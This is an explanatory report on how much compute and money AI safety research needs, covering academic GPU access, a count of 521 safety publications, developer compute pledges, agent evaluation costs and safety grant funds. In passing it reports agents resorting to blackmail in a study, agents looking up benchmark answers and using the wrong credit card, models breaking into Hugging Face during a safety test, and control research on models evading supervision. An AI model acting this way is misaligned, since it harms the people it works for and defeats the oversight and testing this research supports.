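This comparison is unfair because it sets a small safety experiment against the largest kind of capability project. A capability researcher who retrains the same model on 10 million tokens of mathematics problems also uses 4.2 × 10¹⁷ operations. The gap between typical published studies may be small or absent. Hao, Huang and colleagues examined 5,889 papers on large general-purpose models accepted by eight leading conferences between 2022 and 2024 (*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, 2025). The median paper used four GPUs. Papers on pre-training used significantly more, but the other differences were not statistically significant. Papers on security, the category closest to safety, had a lower median than the rest, but the difference could have been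 due to chance.

Those figures are incomplete because only about one paper in six reported how many GPUs it used. Hao and colleagues were able to compare 140 papers with their authors' accounts, and in 46% of cases the authors had used more GPUs than the paper reported. Those authors probably used some of the extra GPUs for experiments they left out of the paper. A fair estimate for a safety study would also include failed attempts and repeated runs. But even if the retraining project took 100 runs, the company's training would still have used 150,000 times as much compute.

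Some safety research needs pre-training too. To test whether removing dangerous material from the training text works, researchers may have to train one model on the filtered text and another on the full text. Khandelwal and colleagues' measurements show that training a model with 1 billion parameters takes 18 days on four A100s, so training both would take 36 days. With 6.9 billion parameters, each model would take 170 days. Evaluating agents can also be expensive, even when it involves no training.

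The low-compute argument therefore holds for research that reuses already trained models, whatever its purpose, but less well for safety research as a whole. It also depends on companies continuing to release open-weight models, because outsiders cannot record the internal activity of a model they can reach only through an API.

### The compute academics have

Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Some better-equipped respondents could use four for weeks, or 8 to 16 for days. Universities mostly supplied their own chips, and 85% of respondents had no budget for renting cloud compute. Four A100s for three days come to 288 chip-hours, enough to repeat the 7-billion-parameter retraining more than 100 times.

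Most respondents already did the kinds of work described in the low-compute argument. Between 70% and 80% used GPUs to retrain models, run them or train small ones, and 57% used them to analyse models. Only 17% pre-trained models, all with fewer than 1 billion parameters. Even so, two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their compute at three out of five or lower, and most would have run more expensive experiments if they could. Some waited two or three days for an available GPU, and longer before conference deadlines.

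The survey is small and found its respondents through word of mouth, Twitter and academic chat groups. It is also more than two years old, but *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) still cited similar figures in November 2026. An older survey by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that academic and industry researchers reported similar levels of hardware use, and that most of the academics did not name compute as a major reason they might leave for industry. But academia has fallen far behind industry in building large models. Industry produced nearly 90% of the notable AI models of 2024, according to Allen and Taufer, and a count by the research group Epoch AI found none from academia.

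Memory may limit academic safety researchers before processing speed does. A model's parameters usually take two bytes each, so a 70-billion-parameter model fills 140 gigabytes and needs two 80-gigabyte A100s just to load. A trillion-parameter model would need 25. In the 2024 survey, 41% of respondents could not spread one job across several machines, and one respondent said this made it hard to work with models above 7 billion parameters. As open-weight models grow, researchers with four GPUs will have to study smaller or compressed versions, or pay someone else to run the full model.

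Averages also hide large differences between institutions. One respondent, at an American liberal arts college, had four desktop GPUs in a single computer, while Swiss universities were about to share 10,000 much faster chips. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research*, a 2024 report from a US National Science Foundation workshop, describes typical shared campus systems as having a few hundred data-centre GPUs. According to the same report, some academics can use far larger clusters by working with companies such as Google and Meta, but they cannot always publish the results, which is a serious drawback for independent research.

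Public computing programmes only partly reduce these differences. Allen and Taufer report that between 2014 and 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive US universities made up about 71% of the users of the country's shared academic computers and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time.

It is unclear how much better academic work would be with more chips. Hao and colleagues found that institutions with more computing power tended to publish more highly cited papers, though GPU count alone mattered only modestly. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) bases the claim in its title on papers from leading language-processing conferences. Neither finding settles what extra chips would do, because well-known groups tend to attract both equipment and citations.

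### The 521 publications

A study posted in 2026 on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers publish, examined how much safety research depends on access to the most capable models. Its author took 521 papers and blog posts, dated 2019 to 2025, from three yearly reviews of technical AI safety work. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 477 of them from 1 to 4 and could not classify the other 44.

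| Score | Meaning | Example | Publications | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Needed no AI model | A mathematical definition of reward hacking, where a system exploits flaws in its stated goal | 59 | 12.4% |
| 2 | A non-frontier model was enough | A defence against unforeseen failures, tested on Llama 2 7B and two older models | 248 | 52.0% |
| 3 | Stronger models helped, but weaker ones also showed the main result | Tests of whether AI agents resort to blackmail | 157 | 32.9% |
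| 4 | The main result depended on a frontier model | OpenAI's training of its o1 model to reason about safety rules | 13 | 2.7% |

Almost two-thirds of the publications (64.4%) therefore needed either no model or only a non-frontier one. A paper scored 4 only if there was evidence that its main result could not have been obtained without a frontier model. The blackmail study included OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which were frontier models at the time, but it scored 3 because DeepSeek-R1, which the scoring treated as below the frontier, also resorted to blackmail in 79% of trials of the main scenario.

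The share of publications that depended on the frontier was 6.5% in 2023 and 1.9% in 2025, so it did not grow as models improved. The share that needed no model or only a non-frontier one changed more, falling from 88.0% in 2019–2022 to 61.3% in 2023 as capable chat models appeared. It has changed little since.

Other results support the view that strong models matter. Of the 96 scored papers with the most citations per year, 7.3% were frontier-dependent and 47.9% had benefited from stronger models. Frontier developers were involved in 36.3% of the publications with known author affiliations, but in 52.0% of the highly cited ones.

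The need also varied greatly by type of research. Evaluation work relied most on strong models, with 62.5% of it scoring 3. Interpretability, which tries to explain how models work internally, needed them much less: 86.5% of its 104 publications scored 1 or 2, as did all 43 theory publications. Research on controlling AI systems had the highest frontier-dependent share, 8.9%. Testing a method for supervising an untrustworthy model requires a model capable of evading that supervision.

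These differences matter more to independent researchers than the overall average does. A small group can do interpretability or theory without asking a developer for anything, but a group that evaluates new models has to work out how to get access to them.

### Problems with the count

The automated scoring is good enough to support the claim that frontier dependence is rare, but not the exact percentages. The author scored ten papers by hand and agreed with the language model on five. The other five differed by one point, and the model's score was higher in four. None of the ten scored 4, so this check could not measure how often the model misjudged the most important category. The author also had 100 papers scored again under two sets of instructions, one favouring each side of the debate. The frontier-dependent share ranged from 0% to 5%, and the share that stronger models had helped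 ranged from 30% to 40%.

A more serious problem is that researchers choose projects they can carry out. Someone with four GPUs and no access to unreleased models will rarely attempt a study that needs such a model. The count leaves out studies that nobody could run, so the low share of frontier-dependent papers may partly reflect a lack of access. Papers with authors at frontier developers offer a partial check, since some of those authors could use their companies' best models. Only 6.1% of these papers were frontier-dependent, and 47.3% needed no model or only a non-frontier one, which suggests that access does not explain most of the result. But developers keep some work private, and that work probably relies on frontier models more than their published work does.

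The yearly reviews also reflect a choice about what counts as safety research. In 2020 a forum essay, *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, argued that academics in neighbouring fields such as robustness contribute about as much to AI safety as people who describe their work that way, even after discounting the academics' work by 80%. One reader replied that alignment probably needs people who focus on it, and that work aimed at something else would not help much with the core problems. If the essay is right, the reviews leave out a large body of research, much of which universities could do with their ordinary equipment.

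Citations are a poor measure of influence. A paper from OpenAI or Anthropic attracts readers partly because of who wrote it, and citation databases often miss blog posts and reports. The 7.3% figure also represents only seven papers. Influential work probably uses strong models more often, but this count doesn't show that the strong models made it influential.

The data stop at the end of 2025, and models have improved greatly since then. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety test. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) cited the incident as evidence that some of the riskiest behaviour can appear before a model's release. Older models may be unable to do anything comparable. One incident does not establish a trend, but a count of 2026 publications could well show more dependence on frontier models,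 at least in evaluation and control research.

The models that count as "non-frontier" also change over time. Llama 2 7B, which was enough for the defence in the table, came out of earlier capability research. Safety researchers can often work a year or two behind the frontier, but they could not necessarily have made the same progress with 2019 models.

The study measured how much each paper depended on capable models, which can differ widely from the chip-hours it used. A researcher who sends a few hundred questions to a new frontier model may spend very little and still depend on it completely. Another who pre-trains dozens of small models may need weeks on a university cluster, yet the paper would score only 2. The count therefore cannot show that safety research is cheap. Of the 330 papers whose models the author could classify, 64.2% used both open and closed models, so the researchers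 may have had to pay API charges as well as run GPUs, and neither expense affected the score.

### What the developers say

Anthropic and OpenAI argued in 2023 that safety research needs frontier models. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, Anthropic gave this as a major reason for its existence. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. He called discussing safety and capability separately a false dichotomy, though he wanted safety to progress faster relative to capability.

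The argument for this view is that some dangers, such as skilled deception, may appear only in very capable models, and some safety techniques may work only on them. Researchers using models far behind the frontier could then spend years on problems that turn out not to matter. Critics reply that this argument gives companies an excuse to build the systems that create the danger. The count supports the companies' view for control research and some evaluations, but not for safety research in general.

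Anthropic still puts frontier research at the centre of its strategy. It calls itself "first and foremost a research lab" in its October 2026 registration statement for selling shares, as the economist Li Gan notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026). Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) lists solving the technical problems of AI safety as the first of its five goals. But the company's position on speed has changed. According to Gan, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for slowing development and using the time gained for safety research. That proposal makes sense only if researchers can make substantial progress with the models they already have.

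OpenAI has also moved towards a middle position. It now accepts that outsiders are as well placed as frontier developers to do many, but not all, kinds of alignment research. The 521 publications suggest something similar.

### Reserving compute for safety

The best figure for how much compute a developer uses for safety work comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026. The company estimated that safety work used about 6% of its AI research and development compute between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The estimate covers a single week, and Gan notes that it relied on best-effort labelling of each job's purpose.

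Six per cent of a frontier developer's research compute is still a large amount. Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, according to the registration statement. If half of that went to research, 6% of that half would be about $170 million in three months, more than the UK AI Security Institute receives in a year. Safety researchers with plenty of compute evidently find uses for it, which counts against the argument that safety research needs little compute, though some of that work may also improve the company's products.

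OpenAI made the best-known promise to reserve compute. In July 2023 it pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to Superalignment, a new effort led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. People familiar with the team told Kahn (2024), for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that the company never delivered the promised compute. OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for GPUs, according to Quartz's summary of the same reporting. Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work into other research groups (Goldman, 2024).

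Kahn's report in Fortune relies on unnamed sources. One source said OpenAI had never settled whether the pledge meant 20% in each of the four years or 5% a year. The pledge's public wording also limited it to a share of the compute OpenAI had in 2023. Epoch AI reports that the company's data-centre capacity then grew about threefold a year until 2025, or roughly ninefold in two years. By 2025, 20% of the 2023 amount would have been about 2% of the total, and 5% would have been about 0.6%. A pledge set as a share of current compute would grow with the company's capacity.

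Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers went further in *Science* in 2024, calling for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. That is more than five times Anthropic's 6%, but the two figures measure different things because budgets include salaries and "ethical use" covers more than safety research. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposed minimum shares of compute for customers and for safety research that the developer conducts openly.

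If a developer gives safety more compute, something else must get less. Gan models the choice between taking it from customers and taking it from capability research. The model starts with 50% of compute in capability research, 5% in safety and 45% serving customers. The 5% is an assumption, not a measurement, though it happens to be close to Anthropic's figure for research compute alone. Gan also assumes that half of what safety researchers learn needs no dedicated compute and that the rest grows with the square root of safety's share:

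learning = ½ + ½ × √(new share ÷ 5%)

Doubling the share to 10% therefore raises the rate of learning by only about a fifth. Under the model's main assumptions, the compute should come from customers if they could use more than 63.5% of it once the race to build stronger models ended. Otherwise, some should also come from capability research. The answer changes if research already takes a large enough share, and Gan argues that Anthropic's 2026 accounts point towards cutting capability research. The model is useful for working out who would give up compute, but it cannot show how much compute safety work needs, because Gan assumed the returns to safety compute instead of estimating them.

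Any such rule would be hard to enforce. Anthropic manages its compute as one pool and plans the total, not each job. Even with perfect records, an auditor would have to decide how to classify work that makes a model both safer and more capable. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies joined in September 2026, provides for independent audits of their safety controls but sets no minimum for safety compute. Anthropic plans to host embedded evaluators from several organisations and let them monitor measurements such as its compute allocation, which would let outsiders check the 6%.

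## The Holistic Agent Leaderboard: what it costs to evaluate AI agents

In the count of 521 publications, evaluation relied on strong models more than any other kind of safety research did, and many of the strongest models now work as agents. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), run by a team at Princeton University, is the most detailed public record of what it costs to test agents. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2025) reports 21,730 rollouts of 9 models on 9 benchmarks in programming, web browsing, scientific research and customer service, which cost about $40,000.

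HAL provides software that can run almost any agent on any of the nine benchmarks. It spreads the tests over hundreds of rented computers, so tests that would take weeks one after another finish in hours. The software records every call to the model and what it cost, and the public leaderboard shows the cost next to the score. The team also searches the records for behaviour that the scores don't show. Some agents looked up a benchmark's answers on the Hugging Face website instead of working them out, and some booked flights with the wrong credit card.

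According to Princeton University's *HAL*, the total had grown to 26,597 rollouts by November 2026, but the team had stopped adding new models so it could work on measuring reliability.

### Why agents cost more to test

An evaluator can score a model on fixed questions with one call to the model per question, but an agent works in steps, and each step needs a new call. The agent might open a web page, read it, run some code, find an error and try again. At each step, the model usually has to reread the record of all earlier steps. If each step adds 1,000 tokens to that record, the model reads 1,000 tokens at the first step and 50,000 at the fiftieth, or about 1.3 million over the whole attempt, called a rollout. HAL's rollouts used 2.5 billion tokens, an average of about 115,000 each.

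The evaluator also has to choose a scaffold, the software around the model that supplies its instructions, tools and control logic. The choice can change both the score and the cost. When the Princeton team moved Claude Opus 4.5 to a scaffold based on Anthropic's Claude Code, the model improved so much on a benchmark that involves reproducing the results of scientific papers that the team declared the benchmark solved. Its score was 95.5% after they corrected grading errors by hand. An evaluator who can afford to test only one scaffold may therefore wrongly conclude that a model can't do a task.

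### The cost formula

A simple formula gives the cost of running an evaluation:

cost = models × tasks × repeats × price per rollout

HAL spent $40,000 on 21,730 rollouts, or about $1.84 each. The evaluation covered nine models and nine benchmarks, at an average of $494 for each of the 81 model-benchmark pairs. Some pairs involved several scaffolds or settings, so a single pass through a benchmark usually cost less. After the HAL team had added more runs, *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) put the total at about $46,000 for 242 passes, or about $190 a pass.

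HAL ran most tasks only once with each agent. Running everything eight times would cost about $320,000, nearly two-thirds of what the IndiaAI Mission sets aside for safety in an average year. This estimate excludes the salaries of the people who set up the tests and check the grading. Before HAL, setting up one benchmark could take a person a week.

### Why repeats matter

An agent that completes a task once may fail it on the next attempt. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced a stricter measure for simulated customer service, the share of tasks that an agent completes in all of *k* attempts. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, completed fewer than 25% of the retail tasks in all eight attempts. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a Hugging Face article, describes this as a drop from 60% on a single run to 25% when all eight must succeed.

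If every task had the same 60% chance of success and the runs were independent, the agent would pass all eight attempts on only 0.6⁸, or 1.7%, of tasks. The actual figure was 25%, so the agent completed some tasks almost every time and others only occasionally. A company that wants to give the agent only the tasks it completes reliably needs more than one run of each task to identify them.

Newer models have the same problem. *E-Bench* (2026) gave agents product-management tasks that required exactly the right changes to live records. GPT-5.5 completed 83% of the tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 58% in all three. For Kimi-K3, the best performer on average, the figures were 88% and 59%.

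HAL's three best agents on a set of 50 airline tasks scored 56%, 56% and 54%, so one task separates first place from third. The standard error for a score of 56% on 50 tasks is about 7 percentage points. Repeating the same tasks would measure how consistently each agent performs on them, but testing on more tasks is necessary to learn how well the scores carry over to other airline work.

A full test of reliability requires additional runs besides repeats of the same task. Rabanser and colleagues used five rewordings of each task, which roughly doubled the number of rollouts, and their runs with faulty tools and altered data formats added more. They also found that the same agent's token and compute use varied widely from run to run, especially on GAIA, a benchmark of 165 questions that require web browsing and working with files. An evaluator therefore cannot safely set a budget from one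 trial run.

### How widely prices vary

Ndzomga collected the cost of a single pass through seven of HAL's benchmarks. The figures cover fees paid to model providers.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Median pass | Most expensive pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAU-bench Airline (customer service) | 50 | $22 | $180 |
| USACO (programming contests) | 307 | $56 | $276 |
| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing papers) | 45 | $66 | $510 |
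| SciCode (scientific programming) | 65 | $67 | $625 |
| GAIA (research questions) | 165 | $140 | $2,829 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini (fixing software) | 50 | $163 | $1,600 |
| Online Mind2Web (using websites) | 300 | $276 | $1,610 |

Most of the spread comes from the choice of model and scaffold. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.10 and $0.40. Five passes through GAIA would cost about $700 at the median price and about $14,000 at the highest. Kapoor and colleagues did not run Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because they expected that to cost about $20,000, half as much as everything else combined.

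More expensive runs were often no more accurate. On Online Mind2Web, GPT-5 with one scaffold scored 42% for $171, while Claude Sonnet 4 with another scored 40% for $1,577. On SciCode, two agents tied at 9.2%, one for $111 and the other for $1.74. The GAIA run that cost over $2,800 scored 28.5%, while a later agent reached 74.5% for $178. Kapoor and colleagues also compared the same models at lower and higher reasoning effort, and in 21 of 36 cases the extra effort did not improve accuracy.

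A business can choose a cheaper agent, but a safety evaluator often can't, because the evaluator must find out what a particular model will do, and the newest model may be expensive. The evaluator can save money by using a cheaper scaffold, but may then underestimate what the model can do.

Harder tasks raise the price again. PaperBench asks an agent to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. Fees for OpenAI's o1, an older model, came to about $400 a paper, or $8,000 in total. Automated grading added $1,320, and rented GPUs brought the cost of one evaluation to about $9,500. Eight repeats would cost about $76,000. OpenAI, which built PaperBench, also offers a version that grades the code without running it. That version costs about $4,200, but it cannot show whether the code produces the paper's results.

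### Cutting the number of tasks

Researchers have found large savings in tests made of fixed questions. HELM, a broad set of language-model tests released by Stanford University in 2022, cost up to $10,926 per model. Researchers later cut the compute by a factor of 100 to 200 and got nearly the same ranking. Another group reduced a 14,000-question exam to 100 questions with an error of about 2%. This works because many questions are redundant. If a hundred questions separate good models from weak ones in the same way, the evaluator needs only one of them.

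Agent benchmarks have fewer tasks to cut, since most contain only dozens or hundreds, and each remaining task still needs a full rollout. Results also depend on the scaffold, so a selection that works for one group of agents may fail for the next. Ndzomga's solution keeps only tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents passed. If *p* is the share that passed, the information a task gives about differences in ability is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*). This product is 0.25 for a task that half of agents pass and 0.09 for one that 90% pass.

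The filter removed 44–70% of tasks, which *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports as a 2 to 3.5-fold saving. Agent rankings stayed largely accurate. In the hardest test, on agents whose scaffolds had not been used to select the tasks, the best selection method still ordered about 90% of pairs correctly. Predictions of the agents' actual scores were much less accurate. The filter also needs results from earlier agents, so somebody must first pay to run the full benchmark. It failed on SciCode, where only four tasks fell in the middle range.

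The loss of accurate scores matters a great deal for safety work, because a government may need to know whether any agent can break into a company's network, not just which agent is better. The filter discards the tasks that almost no earlier agent could do, which are the ones where a dangerous new ability would show up.

Tests that involve training models can hardly be shortened. Assessing one new model design on The Well, a collection of 16 scientific datasets, takes 80 training runs of 12 hours each and costs about $2,400. The training can't be skipped because the test measures the trained model. RE-Bench, which METR built to compare AI agents with human experts at machine-learning research, has the same problem on a smaller scale. One pass through its seven tasks takes between 56 and 336 hours on an H100, an expensive data-centre GPU.

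### What small compute limits hide

Evaluators usually limit how many tokens an agent may use before they stop it and record a failure. A low limit saves money, but the agent might have succeeded with more tokens. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how much this matters by running six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks. They gave each model five attempts at every task without telling it whether its answers were right, and five more in which they told it after each answer. The limits were 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, mostly far above the usual ones. They also included earlier results from two cybersecurity tests with limits of 50 and 100 million tokens, bringing the total to 12 models.

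| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | New limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (fixing software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

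The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because their usual limits were already high. That doesn't explain HealthBench, where the usual limit was tiny and a much larger one still made little difference. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. The FrontierMath result is uncertain because it is based on 12 tasks. Telling a model whether each answer is right gives it help it would lack in many real uses. On Humanity's Last Exam, the average gain was 15.5 points with that help and 8.3 without it.

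The cybersecurity results matter most for safety. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the agents solved about 8% of the institute's short hacking tasks only after using at least 10 million tokens. No model completed a longer simulated attack on a company's network with a limit below 30 million tokens. AISI also estimated the models' time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, it was about 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. Measured progress over the previous year was also about 60% faster with the higher limit.

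Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per attempt can make an evaluation up to 20 times as expensive. Suppose an outsider ran AISI's 71 short hacking tasks five times each on a model that costs $10 per million tokens. If every attempt reached the limit, the bill would be about $8,900 at the lower limit and $177,500 at the higher one. The real bill could be much lower, because successful attempts stop early and providers discount text the model has already read, but tokens the model writes cost several times more than those it reads.

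A success within a low token limit still proves that an agent has a dangerous ability, but a failure may only mean that it ran out of tokens. Convincing negative results will probably keep getting more expensive as agents take on longer work, since AISI found that the tokens a task needs grow roughly in line with the time a person would take. A task that would take a person an hour takes an agent millions of tokens, and a week-long one takes billions.

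### Prices in the second half of 2026

The HAL figures mostly describe models from 2025. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, running it once through the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a set of tests of knowledge, reasoning and agent work, cost $9,940. The older Claude Opus 4.8 cost $4,970, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*. HAL had spent an average of about $4,400 per model across its nine benchmarks. The tests differ, so the comparison is rough, but evaluating a leading model once still cost thousands of dollars.

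Prices have since both risen and fallen. In July, Claude Opus 5 slightly outscored Fable 5 for less money, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs the index, reported that in September Claude Fable 5.1 cost 20% more per task than Fable 5, even though Anthropic had cut the price of rereading stored text by 75%. The company also reported that in November Google's Gemini 4 Neon cost about 17% less per task than its predecessor.

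The cost of evaluating a single model can also vary with its effort setting. Artificial Analysis found that, on one test of professional work, Claude Opus 5 wrote about eight times as many tokens at its highest effort setting as at its lowest. A budget based on the default setting may therefore be far too small to test the model at its best.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) used prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and found that the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, while the cost of running the best models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. An outsider who waits a year can repeat this year's test for a fraction of the price, but by then developers will have released stronger models. The talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* estimated that evaluating new abilities thoroughly and on time costs perhaps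 millions of dollars a year.

### Ways to lower the bill

Several groups often pay to run the same test because the first one published only a final score. Every Eval Ever, a project of the EvalEval Coalition, offers a common format for results so that others can reuse them. According to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*, each record includes who produced the result, which model they tested and how they accessed it, the settings they used, and how to read the scores. Evaluators can also include the model's answer to every question, so someone studying reliability could start from another group's first run and pay only for the repeats.

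*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, which promotes the format, argues that using each expensive result twice would save more than all the methods for shortening tests combined. That is doubtful, because using each result twice halves the cost, which is at the low end of what Ndzomga's filter saves. Sharing also doesn't reduce the cost of first testing a new model, since there are no results to share yet. Agents that can browse the web may find published answers, so HAL encrypts its records before sharing them.

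Evaluators can also save money by running expensive tests only when the results could change a decision. France's national institute for AI evaluation recommends starting with light tests and going deeper if they reveal something, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). This suits an evaluator with little money, but light tests can miss abilities that appear only with a large budget. AISI is trying to predict the results of expensive runs from cheap ones, though it still lists this as an open question. If this works, it would help outsiders more than any other remedy here.

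HAL, *The Open Agent Leaderboard* and the agent benchmark in *Beyond Task Success* (2026) report cost beside accuracy, which makes wasteful spending visible. In a review of ways to measure agents, METR notes that a score at one fixed budget is enough when more spending barely changes it, but that otherwise the measure has to account for spending. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 published sources and found that 42 gave no token limit and 57 gave no cost limit. Dollar figures go out of date quickly (the price of OpenAI's o3 fell by 80% after its release), so evaluators should report tokens too. Better reporting helps other evaluators plan their runs, but they still need funding to carry them out.

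The remaining option is subsidy. HAL relies on the same mix of philanthropic and university money and company credits as the Princeton reliability study. Credits probably cost a developer less than their face value, so they are easy to give, but they make the evaluator dependent on a company whose products it is testing. Grants from other sources avoid this dependence, and a few hundred thousand dollars would cover a repeated test on the scale of HAL.

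Some evaluators can afford these costs. The annual budget of the UK's AI safety institute would pay for HAL's eight-repeat version hundreds of times over. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* lists AI safety institutes among the groups that now run short of money before they run into technical limits, but that is hard to believe of the UK institute. It is much more plausible for a university group, and even one pass through PaperBench may be too expensive for an individual.

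The claim that safety research is cheap is therefore true of many studies, such as theory and brief retraining, but not of repeated tests of frontier agents. Each added repeat, scaffold or increase in the token limit raises the cost of those tests, and an evaluator who saves money by cutting back on any of these learns less about whether the agent is safe to use.

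## The Alignment Project and the AI Safety Fund: grants from pooled government and company money

Two funds have given independent researchers grants large enough to pay for repeated tests of AI agents. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with money from governments, companies and philanthropists. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the AI Safety Fund with philanthropic partners in late 2023. In both funds, companies help pay for research into the dangers of their own products, so it matters a great deal who picks the projects.

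### How the Alignment Project chooses

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) started the Alignment Project with just over £15 million. The first backers included Canada's AI safety institute, the public research funder UK Research and Innovation, the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. OpenAI, Microsoft, Australia's AI safety institute and three smaller funders joined in February 2026 and brought the total to £27 million, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

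The grants fund research on how to stop AI systems from doing dangerous things even when they try to, and how to design systems that don't try. This is narrower than safety research as a whole, but AISI invited economists, mathematicians and cognitive scientists who had never worked on AI, and it accepted theory as readily as experiments.

Applicants first sent in a short form, with up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on what they would produce and 200 on the budget. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, which calls them research sponsors, judged the forms on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the strength of the team, and a proposal had to pass on all five. Each shortlisted team then had about four weeks to improve its proposal with a sponsor's help. After that, the sponsors had no say. A separate panel reviewed the full applications, and a selection board made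 the final decisions. According to the institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), this was to avoid bias towards teams the sponsors had helped.

More than 800 applications arrived from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60.

success rate = 60 ÷ 800 = 7.5%

average grant = £27 million ÷ 60 = £450,000

The true success rate is slightly lower, because AISI gives the number of applications only as "800+". Only about one application in eight passed the first stage, but 59% of the shortlisted teams won a grant. AISI's timetable allowed a single week between the deadline and the first-stage results, which is very little time to judge 800 proposals from many disciplines. AISI probably rejected some good ideas from people new to the subject at this stage.

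Individual grants varied widely around the average, from £50,000 to £1 million. Four Canadian projects each received C$165,000 (about £90,000) for one year, with a possible second year, according to Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*. The £27 million may include computing credits as well as cash, in which case the average cash grant was smaller.

The 60 projects are in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. These include the United States, Canada, Germany and France. Applicants in at least 34 other countries won no grants, though many of those countries may have sent only one or two proposals. AISI could publish applications and awards by country to show whether the selection favoured established research centres.

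Even so, the odds were far better than in India's second call for safety projects, which funded fewer than one applicant in 80.

### What grantees get and what they agree to

Besides money, grantees can get cloud computing from Amazon Web Services and credits for using models through an API. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported when the project began that Anthropic would also supply compute. Each team also has a sponsor from AISI's staff, who typically talks to the team once a month, checks progress against milestones and gives feedback on ideas. This support may be as valuable as the compute to an economist who has never trained a model.

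The terms suit universities better than small organisations. AISI pays monthly in arrears, after the team has reported on its milestones, so the host has to cover salaries until then. A university can easily do this, but a new nonprofit without reserves may struggle. In exceptional cases, AISI can make one payment in advance. The lead applicant needs an employment contract with the host for the whole grant, so most PhD students can't lead a project. AISI may match people without an institution to a host that receives the money for them.

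Companies could also apply, but instead of a grant they may get venture capital, which means giving up a share of the business. Researchers own what they invent, and the project gets a free licence to use it. Most projects run for six months to two years, and the default is one year.

The terms on publication are the least settled. AISI told applicants that any restrictions would depend on the funder and the type of project, and that they should check with the funder before releasing results. Ordinary grants probably carry few limits, but a researcher who wants to be sure they can publish an embarrassing finding about a backer's model would want the funder's written agreement before starting.

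### OpenAI's fifth of the money

OpenAI gave $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), which is 21% of the total and pays for about 12 projects at the average grant size. OpenAI says its money does not create a new selection process or influence the existing one, and only lets AISI fund more projects that had already passed review.

Full applications were due on 15 October 2025, and AISI planned to decide by 19 November, three months before it announced OpenAI's contribution. The original £15 million would have covered about 33 average grants, so the later money plausibly paid for projects further down an existing list.

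The rules give less protection than OpenAI's statement does. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lets each funder review and score applications by its own criteria. Anthropic, a backer from the start, could have used this right. There is no sign that it did so to steer money away from unwelcome topics, but the published rules would not have prevented it. OpenAI would presumably have the same right in any later round.

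The funding is also only loosely pooled. For some of it, the backers share a set of applicants more than a common fund. Canada's contribution went to four Canadian projects, Britain's science and technology department is paying for a German one, and other funders may sign agreements on their own terms. A list of which funder paid for which project would show whether companies and governments fund different topics.

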